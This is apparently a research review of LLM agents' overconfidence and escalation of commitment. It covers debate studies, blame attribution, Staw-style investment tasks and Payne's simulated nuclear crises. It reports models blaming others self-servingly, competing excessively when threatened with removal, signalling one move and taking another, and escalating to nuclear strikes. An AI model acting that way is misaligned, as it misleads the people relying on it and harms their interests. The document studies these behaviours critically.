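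Even if debaters and observers differed clearly in confidence, the cause could be either that debaters have a side or that they wrote the speeches. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) gives a reason to suspect the writing. A model remembers nothing that is missing from its prompt, so the researchers could ask it for a second estimate without it knowing its first answer, which is impossible with people. The models had a marked bias in favour of their own earlier answers, which raised their confidence and made them reluctant to change their minds. To test whether authorship matters in a debate, one could give a model a side but have another copy write its speeches.

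The same experiments make the debate results more puzzling. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. A debater's opponent contradicts it in every round, yet the average bet goes up. Perhaps being assigned a side makes a model treat criticism as something to rebut rather than as information. Or perhaps the tasks are too different to compare, since one asks for the right answer and the other for a forecast of who will win. The observers' bets would help to decide between these explanations, because if contradiction moves an observer but not the debater, the role must be responsible.

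### The same facts from two roles

The closest thing to this missing control is an experiment about blame. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 cases in which an AI agent had failed and the cause was deliberately unclear. A timeout, for example, might come from a slow server or from the agent's own settings. They showed each case to a model twice, changing only the model's role. It was either the agent that had failed, reflecting on its own work, or an outside auditor. Each time, it had to choose whether the agent or something external was at fault.

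Half of the cases involved two AI agents, one planning and the other carrying out the plan. In 23 of these 100 cases, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the auditor. It did the reverse in 3. A model that answered at random would switch about equally in both directions, so the difference of 20 cases measures self-serving judgement more fairly than the 23 does. The two figures were 23 and 10 for GPT-5, and 31 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The assigned role evidently changed some verdicts on identical facts.

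In the other hundred cases, which involved an agent and a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 94 times whichever role it played, and showed the self-serving pattern only 5 times. Li and colleagues treat the low figure as a sign that more capable models have less of the bias. But GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini all showed the pattern in exactly 23 of the cases between two agents, so capability can't be the full explanation. Assistant training may have taught the model to take the blame when the alternative is to blame a user. If so, the same model might refuse to back down against another firm's agent but give in to a person. The experiment was not designed to test this, and assigning blame is different from bargaining.

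Li and colleagues also tried to remove the effect through training. They taught a small model to start from both a defensive account and a critical one, check each against the evidence, and reach the same verdict from both. On questions about financial documents, its verdict changed with the role in 12.4 per cent of cases, while three larger models without this training changed theirs in 18 to 53 per cent. On database questions the gap was smaller, with 21.9 per cent for the trained model and 25 to 32 per cent for the larger ones. These later tests explicitly told the model to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so part of what the training removed was probably the model's tendency to follow the word "defensive".

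A legal study's design would suit the debates even better. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and a Llama model summarise Swiss criminal judgments as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer, as a judge, and with no role. For private-law cases, the models wrote as each party's lawyer instead of as prosecutor and defence lawyer. Three legally trained annotators rated a sample of the summaries on the facts and reasoning they included and on whether they favoured one party. Having two neutral versions is useful because "judge" is itself a role with its own writing habits, which a comparison with the no-role version can reveal.

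Taking part in an argument does not always make a model firmer. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether an argument from a real exchange would change someone's mind. Every model tested was more easily persuaded when it answered as that person than when it judged as an outside observer. That person was the target of persuasion and did not represent a client. If the result carries over to debates, being argued with would tend to make a model less firm, and the firmness seen in debates would have to come from the instruction to win or the job of representing a side.

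### Arguing for a side one does not hold

Human debaters also overrate their chances of winning, putting them at about 65 per cent. That is close to the models' opening bets of 64.1 per cent when debating copies of themselves, and about eight points below their opening bets when debating different models. The comparison is loose because the people and the models argued in different formats and under different rules, but it suggests that the models' initial overconfidence is not especially unusual.

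People assigned a side in a debate partly come to believe it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that tournament debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward their assigned side. The shift persisted after an hour of argument with the other team and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher, which suggests that the debaters were not just saying what a loyal advocate should say. In an earlier version of the study, from 2019, the researchers separate these factual beliefs from attitudes, which they measured by debaters' willingness to donate to causes on their side. Since people are also overconfident in an assigned side, a model's overconfidence is not by itself evidence that assistant training caused it, and models could have picked it up from human writing.

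Prasad and Nguyen did not record their models' prior views on the motions, so we can't tell how often a model argued for a side it already favoured. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* by asking four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each question five times and dropped any on which rewording changed a model's answer. The models then debated one another on the remaining 145 questions, arguing both positions, with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

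The judge sided with a model more often when it was arguing for its own earlier view. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against that view, it rated those against it as better, especially in clarity and relevance. The judge's own opinions could explain both results. The judge is a language model trained similarly to the debaters and probably shared many of their opinions, so it may have favoured those positions whoever defended them. Carro and colleagues mention the judge's prior beliefs as a possible influence. On this reading, the models did not hold back when arguing for a side they disagreed with. Both an over-advocate and a competent lawyer would behave this way, and the experiment included no point at which a lawyer should have advised a settlement.

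In some of the debates, Carro and colleagues let the models choose their side after reading a description of the judge, who was designed to disagree with them. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. The audience therefore influenced them, but it led them to abandon their position before the debate began, whereas a model that feared looking inconsistent would have had a reason to keep it. The researchers collected no bets, and it would be worth knowing whether models that choose their side grow surer than models that are assigned one.

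There is some reason to expect both sides of a debate between AI agents to grow surer of winning. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) adapted for GPT-4o a classic psychology experiment in which writing in favour of a position shifts the writer's own attitude towards it. The model's stated attitude also shifted, and shifted more when the prompt presented the writing as a free choice. The paper treats this as an analogue of human selfhood. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply that what a model has written stays in the text from which it produces its next words, and can affect its later answers only through that text.

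This more modest account may be enough to explain the rise in confidence in the debates, where a model can see three of its own speeches when it places its last bet. But the model can also see its opponent's speeches, so the account still has to explain why it gives its own more weight. One obvious answer is the role it was given.

### Orders to win

Some debate experiments forbid the model to concede. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a prompt that makes winning the debaters' primary objective and says they are "not allowed to concede or abandon [their] assigned statement". This rule makes sense for studying judges, who need two full cases to compare. But a debater that refuses to yield under it is following instructions, so its refusal is not evidence of what the model would do if it were allowed to concede.

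*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put models under pressure by telling them that the loser of a contest would be "removed from the platform", and they became excessively competitive. Afterwards the researchers told them the result and asked them to reflect. Nearly all accepted the result, although Claude Opus 4 tended to dispute it, and many admitted that they had competed too hard. Losers were more likely to blame the rules for this. These admissions are weak evidence of what drove the earlier conduct, because a model may admit to a fault mainly because the question invites it to. Still, the models' readiness to accept defeat suggests that much of their combativeness was specific to the game and did not last beyond it.

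In a debate, an overconfident advocate does limited harm as long as somebody else decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared judges who heard two AI debaters with judges who consulted a single AI adviser. Among judges who started out unsure, 76.7 per cent reached the right answer after a debate and 56.4 per cent after consulting the adviser. Debate also gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be right. An agent sent to bargain usually has no such judge. It both argues the principal's case and decides whether to accept an offer, so an inflated estimate of its chances directly affects the decision. A principal who wants vigorous advocacy could leave that decision to a separate copy of the agent that has read both sides' messages but has not been told which side it is working for.

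## A failing investment and the executive who championed it

Unlike a debater who is assigned a position, an agent in a long negotiation mostly defends positions it took itself, such as a price it announced two messages ago or a supplier it recommended in the spring. People are often slow to abandon their own choices when these turn out badly. Researchers call it *escalation of commitment* when people put more money or effort into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. A model with this tendency might refuse a good offer just because accepting it would mean dropping an earlier plan.

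### Staw's two divisions

The management scholar Barry Staw devised the best-known test in 1976, with 240 students at the University of Illinois. Each student made financial decisions for an imaginary company with two divisions, consumer and industrial products. Some students chose which division would receive $10 million, while the others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results. For some, the funded division had recovered and the other had declined further, and for the rest the results were reversed. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division themselves and then seen it fail gave it more of the new money than any other group gave the division funded first.

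Staw explained this as self-justification. Taking money away from the division would have meant admitting a mistake, if only to oneself. Unlike an audience cost, this motive should work even when nobody is watching.

Later studies have given the result mixed support. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment very closely with 400 people recruited online. After bad results, participants gave an average of $8.41 million to a division they had chosen and $6.99 million to one that someone else had chosen, as Staw would have predicted. But the gap was larger after good results, when there was no mistake to justify. Perhaps people kept some faith in the division they had initially preferred. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive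 reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects.

The wider literature offers more support for escalation. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies that found strong evidence linking earlier spending of time or money to more escalation. Still, a model that does not escalate in Staw's task may differ less from people than the textbook account suggests.

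### Whether a model sticks to its own choice

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials that gave versions of the task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The first 2,000 trials followed Staw's design. The table compares the results with those of Dhanda and colleagues, and shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

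| First investment | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 8.41 | 4.65 |
| Somebody else's choice, bad results | 6.99 | 5.18 |
| Own choice, good results | 11.49 | 14.41 |
| Somebody else's choice, good results | 9.02 | 14.19 |

The case sets no correct amount for a failing division, so neither $8.41 million nor $4.65 million is a sign of escalation by itself. A sign of escalation would be giving more to a division one chose than to one somebody else chose. After bad results, people gave $1.42 million more to a division they had chosen, while o4-mini gave $0.53 million less to its own choice than to a predecessor's.

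The two conditions differed in more than who had made the first choice. Staw had students write their names on each page to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model, after its first choice, that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. They gave no such warning to the model that inherited a choice. The −$0.53 million therefore combines the effect of having chosen with the effect of the warning, which might have made o4-mini more careful and hidden some attachment to its own choice. Still, being watched did not make the model stubborn. That fits the explanation suggested earlier for Pruitt and Carnevale's negotiators, that accountable people do what they think the watcher wants, since management had asked for good judgement.

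The model's answers also varied far less than people's, with a standard deviation of $0.88 million compared with $5.04 million. Running o4-mini 500 times is more like asking one executive 500 times than asking 500 executives, and rewording the case might well shift the average by more than half a million dollars.

Another worry is that o4-mini may have recognized the experiment, since Staw's paper has about 3,000 citations and the prompts kept its dates of 1967 and 1972. To address this problem, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran famous psychology experiments on language models in their textbook form and again with invented content, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. For the *sunk-cost effect*, in which people continue a project because they have already spent money on it, he took a difference of about 35 percentage points as the human benchmark.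 The model gpt-oss-120B showed no such effect in any version. Recognition therefore can't fully explain that model's good behaviour, and it probably doesn't fully explain o4-mini's either, though the two tasks and models differ.

GPT-4o, an earlier model, had also shown little escalation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) scored it at 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate.

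### Ten searches in the wrong direction

An investment case involves one or two decisions, but a working agent may make dozens, and the record of them stays in its prompt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of failed work makes an agent less likely to switch to a better path. They created small sets of documents about fictional worlds and asked questions such as which organisation the curator of a certain event had founded. Before the agent began, they filled its history with ten searches along a path that never reached the answer or, for comparison, ten equally long searches on neutral topics. They then counted how often the agent switched to the productive path.

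The dead end reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 per cent of runs after the neutral history and in 23.5 per cent after the dead end. In seven others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, switching fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

Xiao and Yu also presented the failed steps as a list of notes, described either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's. The attribution made no detectable difference in any model. For Qwen3-Next, the estimate was 8 points less switching after someone else's work, the opposite of what self-justification would predict. If this is right, an agent keeps following a bad plan because the plan fills its prompt, and telling it that the plan was someone else's idea will not help, though removing the failed steps from its history might.

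But the researchers had written all those steps, so the models may have had little reason to treat them as their own. Kumaran and colleagues used answers the models had actually given, and did find a marked preference for them. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) also describes search agents as irrationally anchored to their own earlier queries and plans. Its test keeps the task and the search results fixed and changes only whether the model "owns" the previous search. The disagreement may depend on whether a label is enough to create ownership or the model must have produced the text itself.

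### Advice to a vice-president

In the second experiment by Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini acted as a consultant to a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. After seeing the results, the vice-president proposed either reinvesting in the same division or switching to the other one, and the model advised on the plan. A model that favours whatever its client wants should approve most plans, including bad ones. Each row covers 500 trials.

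| Results so far | Vice-president's plan | Reported "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues do not define "support", and no single meaning fits all four rows. If it means agreeing with the vice-president, then o4-mini nearly always approved of leaving a successful division and nearly always objected to leaving a failing one, which makes no sense for a model that had divided its own money sensibly. If it means favouring the division that got the first investment, the two rows about switching make sense, but then the model opposed a successful division only when the vice-president wanted to keep funding it.

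The zero is the safest figure to rely on, because on either meaning the model never backed more money for the failing division. It counts against simple deference, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because plans to reinvest got only 5.6 per cent even when the division was doing well. Whatever kept that figure low probably also had an effect after bad results.

Newer models can be more deferential when they have to gather the evidence themselves. In another part of their study, Xiao and Yu had the user add a tentative wrong guess to the question and ask the agent to check it. This cut the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than 40 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The two OpenAI models mostly went wrong during the search. They found documents against the user's guess much less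 often, and when GPT-5.6 Sol opened one, it never went on to adopt the guess. The cause may be partly mechanical, since a query containing the guessed name brings up documents that mention it. The vice-president's consultant had an easier job because it already had all the results.

### Two peers agree to continue

In the third experiment, two models exchanged three rounds of messages after the first investment had gone badly and before the next decision. In one version they were peers who decided together, and in the other a vice-president decided and an assistant could only advise. The peers escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2 per cent), and the vice-president in 115 of 249 (46.2 per cent).

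This differs sharply from how o4-mini behaved when acting alone. In the first experiment, it never put more than $8 million of the $20 million into a failing division it had chosen. Its escalation rate in that experiment was zero, if escalating means giving such a division more than half the money.

We cannot check from the published figures how much money the pairs committed. The paper lists the average share for the consumer division as 0.992 among the peers and 0.462 in the hierarchy, but these are the same numbers as the escalation rates. They would average 0.728 across all the runs, while the reported overall average is 0.487. Somebody apparently put the rates in the wrong column. Until the actual shares are available, the peers' 99.2 per cent escalation rate calls for some caution.

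If the result is real, agreement between copies of the same model might explain the difference between peers and hierarchy. The length of the conversation can't, because both had three rounds. In *The Cost of Consensus*, copies of a model grew more confident as they discussed a problem, even when they were wrong. A peer may go along with a proposal to continue, while an assistant whose whole job is to advise has more reason to object. A researcher could check this by recording which division the first message in each conversation favoured and how often the second speaker disagreed. None of these models had a counterparty to impress, so the answer would matter to any company that has several agents discuss an offer before replying.

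### Twenty years behind the wrong division

In the last experiment, Barkett and colleagues gave o4-mini $50 million to divide and the role of a vice-president of finance who had championed one research division for more than two decades. That division was in decline while a rival was gaining. The character's stock options depended on the declining division, and their reputation and job were at risk. They were also going through a divorce and paying for a child's university education.

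Over 2,000 runs, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95 per cent of the funds, or about $34.5 million. In 97.45 per cent of runs, the share was roughly 60 per cent or more. Barkett and colleagues conclude that attachment to an identity can overwhelm the model's normally rational judgement.

In Staw's task, a person makes a decision, sees it fail and decides again. In this experiment, o4-mini had made no earlier choice, and the prompt told it that it had spent twenty years on the division's side. The first experiment suggests that o4-mini has little loyalty to its own recent choices, while this last one shows that it will play a character who is very loyal to theirs. Profiles of national leaders in simulated crises can also make it hard to separate the model's commitment from the character's.

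Much of that portrayal might be ordinary self-interest. Suppose the company gets back $1.30 for each dollar it invests in the rising division and $1.10 for each dollar it invests in the declining one. Moving $10 million to the declining division then costs the company $2 million. But if the executive's options are worth 5 per cent of what that division brings in, the executive gains 5 per cent of $11 million, or $550,000. An executive with tuition to pay might well move the money, despite having judged both divisions correctly and having no wish to justify past decisions. The executive's interests conflict with the company's, so a model that plays the part faithfully will serve the company badly.

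The other pressures in the biography are harder to interpret. A turnaround would rescue the champion's reputation, but investing more in a failure might be the quickest way to lose the job. The model's job was also at risk in the first experiment, where it gave its failing division less than a quarter of the money. So job risk alone is an unlikely explanation, although the two prompts differ in many other ways.

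The prompt also told the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerns about reputation, which nearly names the bias being tested. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models adopt biases they have just read about in reports of human experiments, even when the report labels the behaviour as biased. The size of the human sample hardly mattered, so the models were not weighing the reports as evidence. In Bose's study, gpt-oss-120B never followed a group's obviously wrong answer until the prompt named the classic conformity experiment, and then it did so in 83.3 per cent of trials on the textbook version. However, naming that experiment hardly affected two Llama models, and naming the sunk-cost experiment had no effect even on gpt-oss-120B. The wording may have contributed to o4-mini's behaviour, but probably only in combination with the rest of the biography.

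Many of the 2,000 runs gave identical answers, so they shouldn't be treated as 2,000 separate judgements. At least a quarter gave exactly 64.61 per cent, which was both the lower quartile and the median. At least another quarter gave exactly 83.60 per cent, which was both the upper quartile and the maximum. The model may have been calculating these figures from something in the prompt. Barkett and colleagues tested the average against an even split, which isn't a neutral baseline when one division is failing. They needed a comparison run with the same financial figures but no biography.

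Nobody seems to have repeated the peer or champion experiments on a newer model. A repeat could test the parts of the biography separately without using more runs than the original. The biography has about five elements: the years of championing, the stock options, the reputation, the job and the family. Including or omitting each one gives 32 versions, and 2,000 runs would allow about 62 of each, with every element present in half of the runs. The most informative versions would tie the options to the rival division but keep the character's twenty years of loyalty to the old one. If o4-mini then moved the money to the rival division, it was playing an executive who wanted to be paid. If it kept the money in the old division, even at the character's own expense, the identity itself was driving the decision.

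## Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises without a concession

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. A game could last up to forty turns, and either leader could back down at any time. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. No model ever chose a move that the game listed as a concession.

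Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. This gives Alpha a reason to threaten nuclear war and Beta a reason to keep the fighting conventional.

### How a turn works

Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the crisis, judges whether the opponent's actions have matched its statements, and rates its own skill at reading the opponent. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it publicly signals what it intends to do, then chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. It must also explain how the action fits the forecast. The text from each phase goes into the prompt for the next, so the model writes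 down its reasoning before it chooses. This rules out the simplest kind of rationalization, inventing reasons after the choice, but the written reasons may still differ from what actually produces the choice.

Both sides choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn ends, so a leader who offers to pull back must act before getting an answer. From the next turn on, the opponent can compare that leader's signal and action in a panel covering the last five turns.

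The actions come from a ladder of thirty options. Payne gave each option a number but showed the models only the names and short descriptions.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts (−38) |
| Start line | 1 | 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Limited sanctions (20) |
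| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450) |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender (850) |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

A side gains territory when its action is higher on the ladder than its opponent's, and the gain grows with the gap. Suppose, using an invented rate, that every 100 points of difference on the ladder are worth half a point of territory. If Alpha launches a tactical nuclear strike (450) while Beta tests a weapon as a demonstration (250), Alpha gains one point of territory. If Beta returns to the start line (0) instead, Alpha gains 2.25. The real rule includes some adjustments, such as giving threats against cities less weight until one side has used a nuclear weapon. A five-point lead in territory wins the game outright.

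The game also ends if one side surrenders completely, if both launch an all-out nuclear attack in the same turn, or if time runs out, in which case the side with more territory wins. One of the eight concessions is to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, but under the rules the opponent can't accept it and end the crisis. If both sides withdraw, the territory stays as it is and another turn begins. Heavy fighting wears down both armies, but civilian deaths don't affect the score.

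### Forty-five returns to the start line

The two sides made about 650 choices in all. The mildest was to return to the start line, which the models picked 45 times (6.9 per cent). They never picked any of the eight milder options available. Even a model close to defeat did not pull back from an outpost or reduce its patrols.

It is odd that the models would return to the start line but go no lower. Returning there means sending all forces back to where they were before the crisis, while the "minimal concession" one step lower consists of symbolic gestures of restraint. A leader whose troops have advanced gives up far more by sending them home than by making a gesture. The scoring doesn't explain the preference, since the two options are only five points apart, which at the invented rate comes to 0.025 points of territory. The models may have avoided words such as "concession", "withdrawal"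 and "surrender", but this can't fully explain the pattern because they also avoided an option with the neutral name "diplomatic de-escalation". It would be easy to rename the options and see whether the models still never choose them.

In a looser sense, the models often conceded. The side that makes the milder move loses territory, so a model that keeps to mild moves against a harsher opponent gives up land, even if those moves aren't called concessions.

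The models also took actions at least 50 points milder than their public signals in about one choice in six. The rate was 10.5 per cent for Claude, 14.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 25.8 per cent for Gemini. The opponent could see both the signal and the action in the following turn, so these were public retreats of the kind that voters punish in Fearon's model. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often did not carry them out.

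A player strongly averse to backing down in public should either threaten less or carry out its threats. These models did neither, at least with their signals. Payne's design invites bluffing, so they may have treated a signal as a minor move in the game and a formal concession as more serious. But the absence of concessions doesn't show that they were strongly averse to going back on their word.

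### Restraint without retreat

GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether the scenario had a deadline. Nine games had none and could run for up to forty turns. In the other twelve, the prompt gave a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and the game ended there.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against the other two models | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Average action | 78 | 200 |
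| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it went to 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Listed concessions | 0 | 0 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly kept its word, avoided nuclear weapons and lost. It often recognized that its restraint was encouraging the opponent, but continued anyway. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a short account for general readers, writes that the losing models "escalated or died trying". GPT-5.2 hardly fits that description in these games, since it neither conceded nor tried very hard to win.

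Its game against its own copy illustrates this best. The two copies played all forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (125), the announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. One side slowly lost territory and finished 0.48 points behind. Neither made a listed concession, although neither showed much willingness to fight. A model's reluctance to concede is therefore separate from its willingness to escalate and may need its own explanation.

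The change under a deadline may be partly a sensible response to the rules. In one game, two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It noted that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. The strike could bring no reprisals because the game then ended, whereas one made with five turns left might have brought five turns of them.

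This reasoning can't account for all the escalation, since half of the deadline games ended more than two turns before the limit. The deadline scenarios also differed from the others in their stakes. In some, the leader faced annihilation or the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times by accident. At nuclear levels, the game sometimes raised an action by one to three rungs at random. GPT-5.2 had chosen rung 950 in one game and rung 725 in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

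### What the models wrote about credibility

The models' written reasoning often expresses concern about looking weak. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude considered backing down but wrote that "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes. Payne counted how often the models reasoned this way. The per-turn figures below are rough estimates, made by dividing his counts by each model's average number of turns per game.

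| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| References to credibility per turn | about 0.7 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |

The prompts encouraged this language. In every reflection phase, the model had to judge its opponent's credibility and how well the opponent judged its own credibility in turn. Payne probably did not count the answers to these standard questions, because they would have produced at least one reference per turn. But a model that has just answered two questions about credibility is likely to mention credibility again when it explains its move.

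GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about commitment in only 62 per cent of its games and mentioned credibility about a third as often per turn as Claude, but it conceded no more often. If fear for its reputation kept a model from conceding, one would expect more concessions in the games where it showed no such reasoning. The lack of such a difference is evidence against that explanation, though it is not decisive, because the models may have had reasons they did not write down.

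The accidents are further evidence. They occurred on 46 turns, and each time the game told only the affected model that the escalation was unintended. An accident is the sort of excuse that Schelling's retreating negotiator looks for, because a leader can call the strike a mistake and step back without appearing to yield to pressure. Payne's prompts even invited the models to consider revealing accidents, but none ever did. Some saw an advantage in seeming reckless, which is also a concern about reputation, and others may have doubted that the opponent would believe them. But a leader who wanted to back down and feared only losing face should have found the excuse useful at least once in 46 turns.

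### Three ideas about training and reputation

Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests two possible explanations, neither of which he tested. Models may learn from training to escalate but not to capitulate, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, whatever the material situation.

Models can give way in other settings. Those in Liang and Xu's trade negotiations reached agreement almost every time, and most of the losers in *The Hunger Game Debate* accepted defeat. If training has made it hard for models to capitulate, it must have done so only in certain kinds of situation, such as stories about war.

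In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest why war might be a special case. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been published on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings whose records seldom become public. A model trained on published text would therefore learn much more about standing firm than about giving in. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, had a similar impression from earlier work. She says in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that AI seems to understand escalation "but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knows why.

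This explanation attributes the behavior to the text used in pretraining, before models are trained to be assistants. It is plausible, but it explains the escalation better than the absence of concessions. GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on the same strategists' writing as the other two models, yet it stayed restrained for forty turns at a time.

Payne also hypothesizes that *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the part of assistant training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, may have caused GPT-5.2's restraint. Raters tend to like diplomatic and harmless answers, so the model may have come to value avoiding escalation even in a game where escalation wins. In his view, this training sets a high threshold for violence, but a deadline can push the model across it. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as an account of why models escalate, but Payne's paper clearly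 presents it as an explanation of restraint.

So the hypothesis doesn't support the idea that assistant training makes agents stubborn, but the two are compatible. A model that has learned to please people might be reluctant both to use violence and to abandon the side it was given, and GPT-5.2 showed both kinds of reluctance in the games without a deadline. Payne admits that he cannot prove the training's effect from outside OpenAI.

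### What the prompts said about backing down

A simpler explanation is that the models did what the prompts implied they should. Payne published the text of all seven scenarios, and each gives the leader a reason not to yield.

| Scenario | Deadline | Observers named in the prompt | Stated consequence of yielding or losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies, regional partners, media | Allies defect to the rival |
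| Power transition (two versions) | None | Other powers, in one version | Challenges around the world, or continued subordination |
| Standoff | 12 turns | None, though alliances would weaken | The rival grows bolder and takes more territory |
| Resource race | 15 turns | None | The rival gets all the minerals |
| First strike | 15 turns | None | Destruction |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | None | The government falls and its leaders face prison or execution |

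In the alliance test, the leader learns from the prompt that three allies have explicitly said they will reconsider their security commitments if he backs down. Within that story, the loss of reputation is a fact, and a leader who refuses to concede may be right. The scenario has set this loss, the value *R* in the test for excessive firmness, high in advance. A model that then writes that the world will see a retreat as weakness may only be repeating its prompt.

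The leader profiles also discourage concessions. President Alpha has suffered early setbacks in foreign policy and worries about appearing weak. Premier Beta has staked his reputation on challenging the international order, and Gemini, playing Beta, wrote that "my reputation is built on challenging the established order". Alpha is also cautious and wants to avoid war, but neither leader has any reason to think that a concession would bring him credit.

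Claude sometimes cited its instructions as the reason for its actions. It explained one threat against enemy cities by citing its role as aggressor and "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". Those words are not in the published scenario texts, so they must come from another part of the prompt. Payne found similar reasoning in all the power-transition games and treats it as support for the theory that rising powers act before their opportunity passes. If the prompt supplied the phrase, the models' use of it is poor evidence for the theory.

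A Hacker News discussion begun by nick238, *Shall we play a game?*, quotes a complaint about another line in the code, a prompt that described nuclear options as potentially "important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". If the quotation is accurate, the line may have encouraged the use of nuclear weapons, but it does less to explain why no side conceded.

Payne anticipated the objection that he had primed the models. He answers that the historical framing cannot have determined their behavior, because all three models played both sides and received the same kinds of profile and scenario, yet behaved very differently. This is a good answer where the models differed, but none of them conceded, and the framing shared by all the games could well have produced that shared result.

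The scoring rules also gave the models little reason to concede. The bicycle agent had an offer to refuse, but nobody makes an offer in the crisis game. One side's territorial gain is the other's loss, so there is no bargaining zone, and withdrawing brings neither peace nor a share of the disputed land. To concede, a model would have to value the lives of imaginary civilians above winning. Perhaps it should, but Payne notes that the code does not specify what the leaders are supposed to want. Without a defined principal, we cannot say whether the models pressed their side further than an informed principal would have liked. The games also can't isolate over-advocacy, because the three models only played leaders and never acted as neutral advisers.

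The models had not received the scoring formula, at least not in numbers, but they received the moves and results of every turn. A capable model would soon infer from these that the milder side loses ground.

Three scenarios, the resource race, the first-strike crisis and the struggle for regime survival, mention no allies or other outside observers, and the models conceded in none of these either. If watching allies had been the main reason for firmness, one would expect at least a few concessions in these scenarios. This counts against reputation as a complete explanation, though less strongly than it first appears, because each scenario gives leaders another, equally strong reason not to concede. In the resource race, the side that is behind at the deadline gets nothing, and the prompt states that there is "no partial victory". In the other two, the losers die or go to prison. Reputation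 could also matter without outside observers, because the opponent in every game remembers earlier turns. A leader might refuse a small concession in turn 3 to discourage demands in turn 4.

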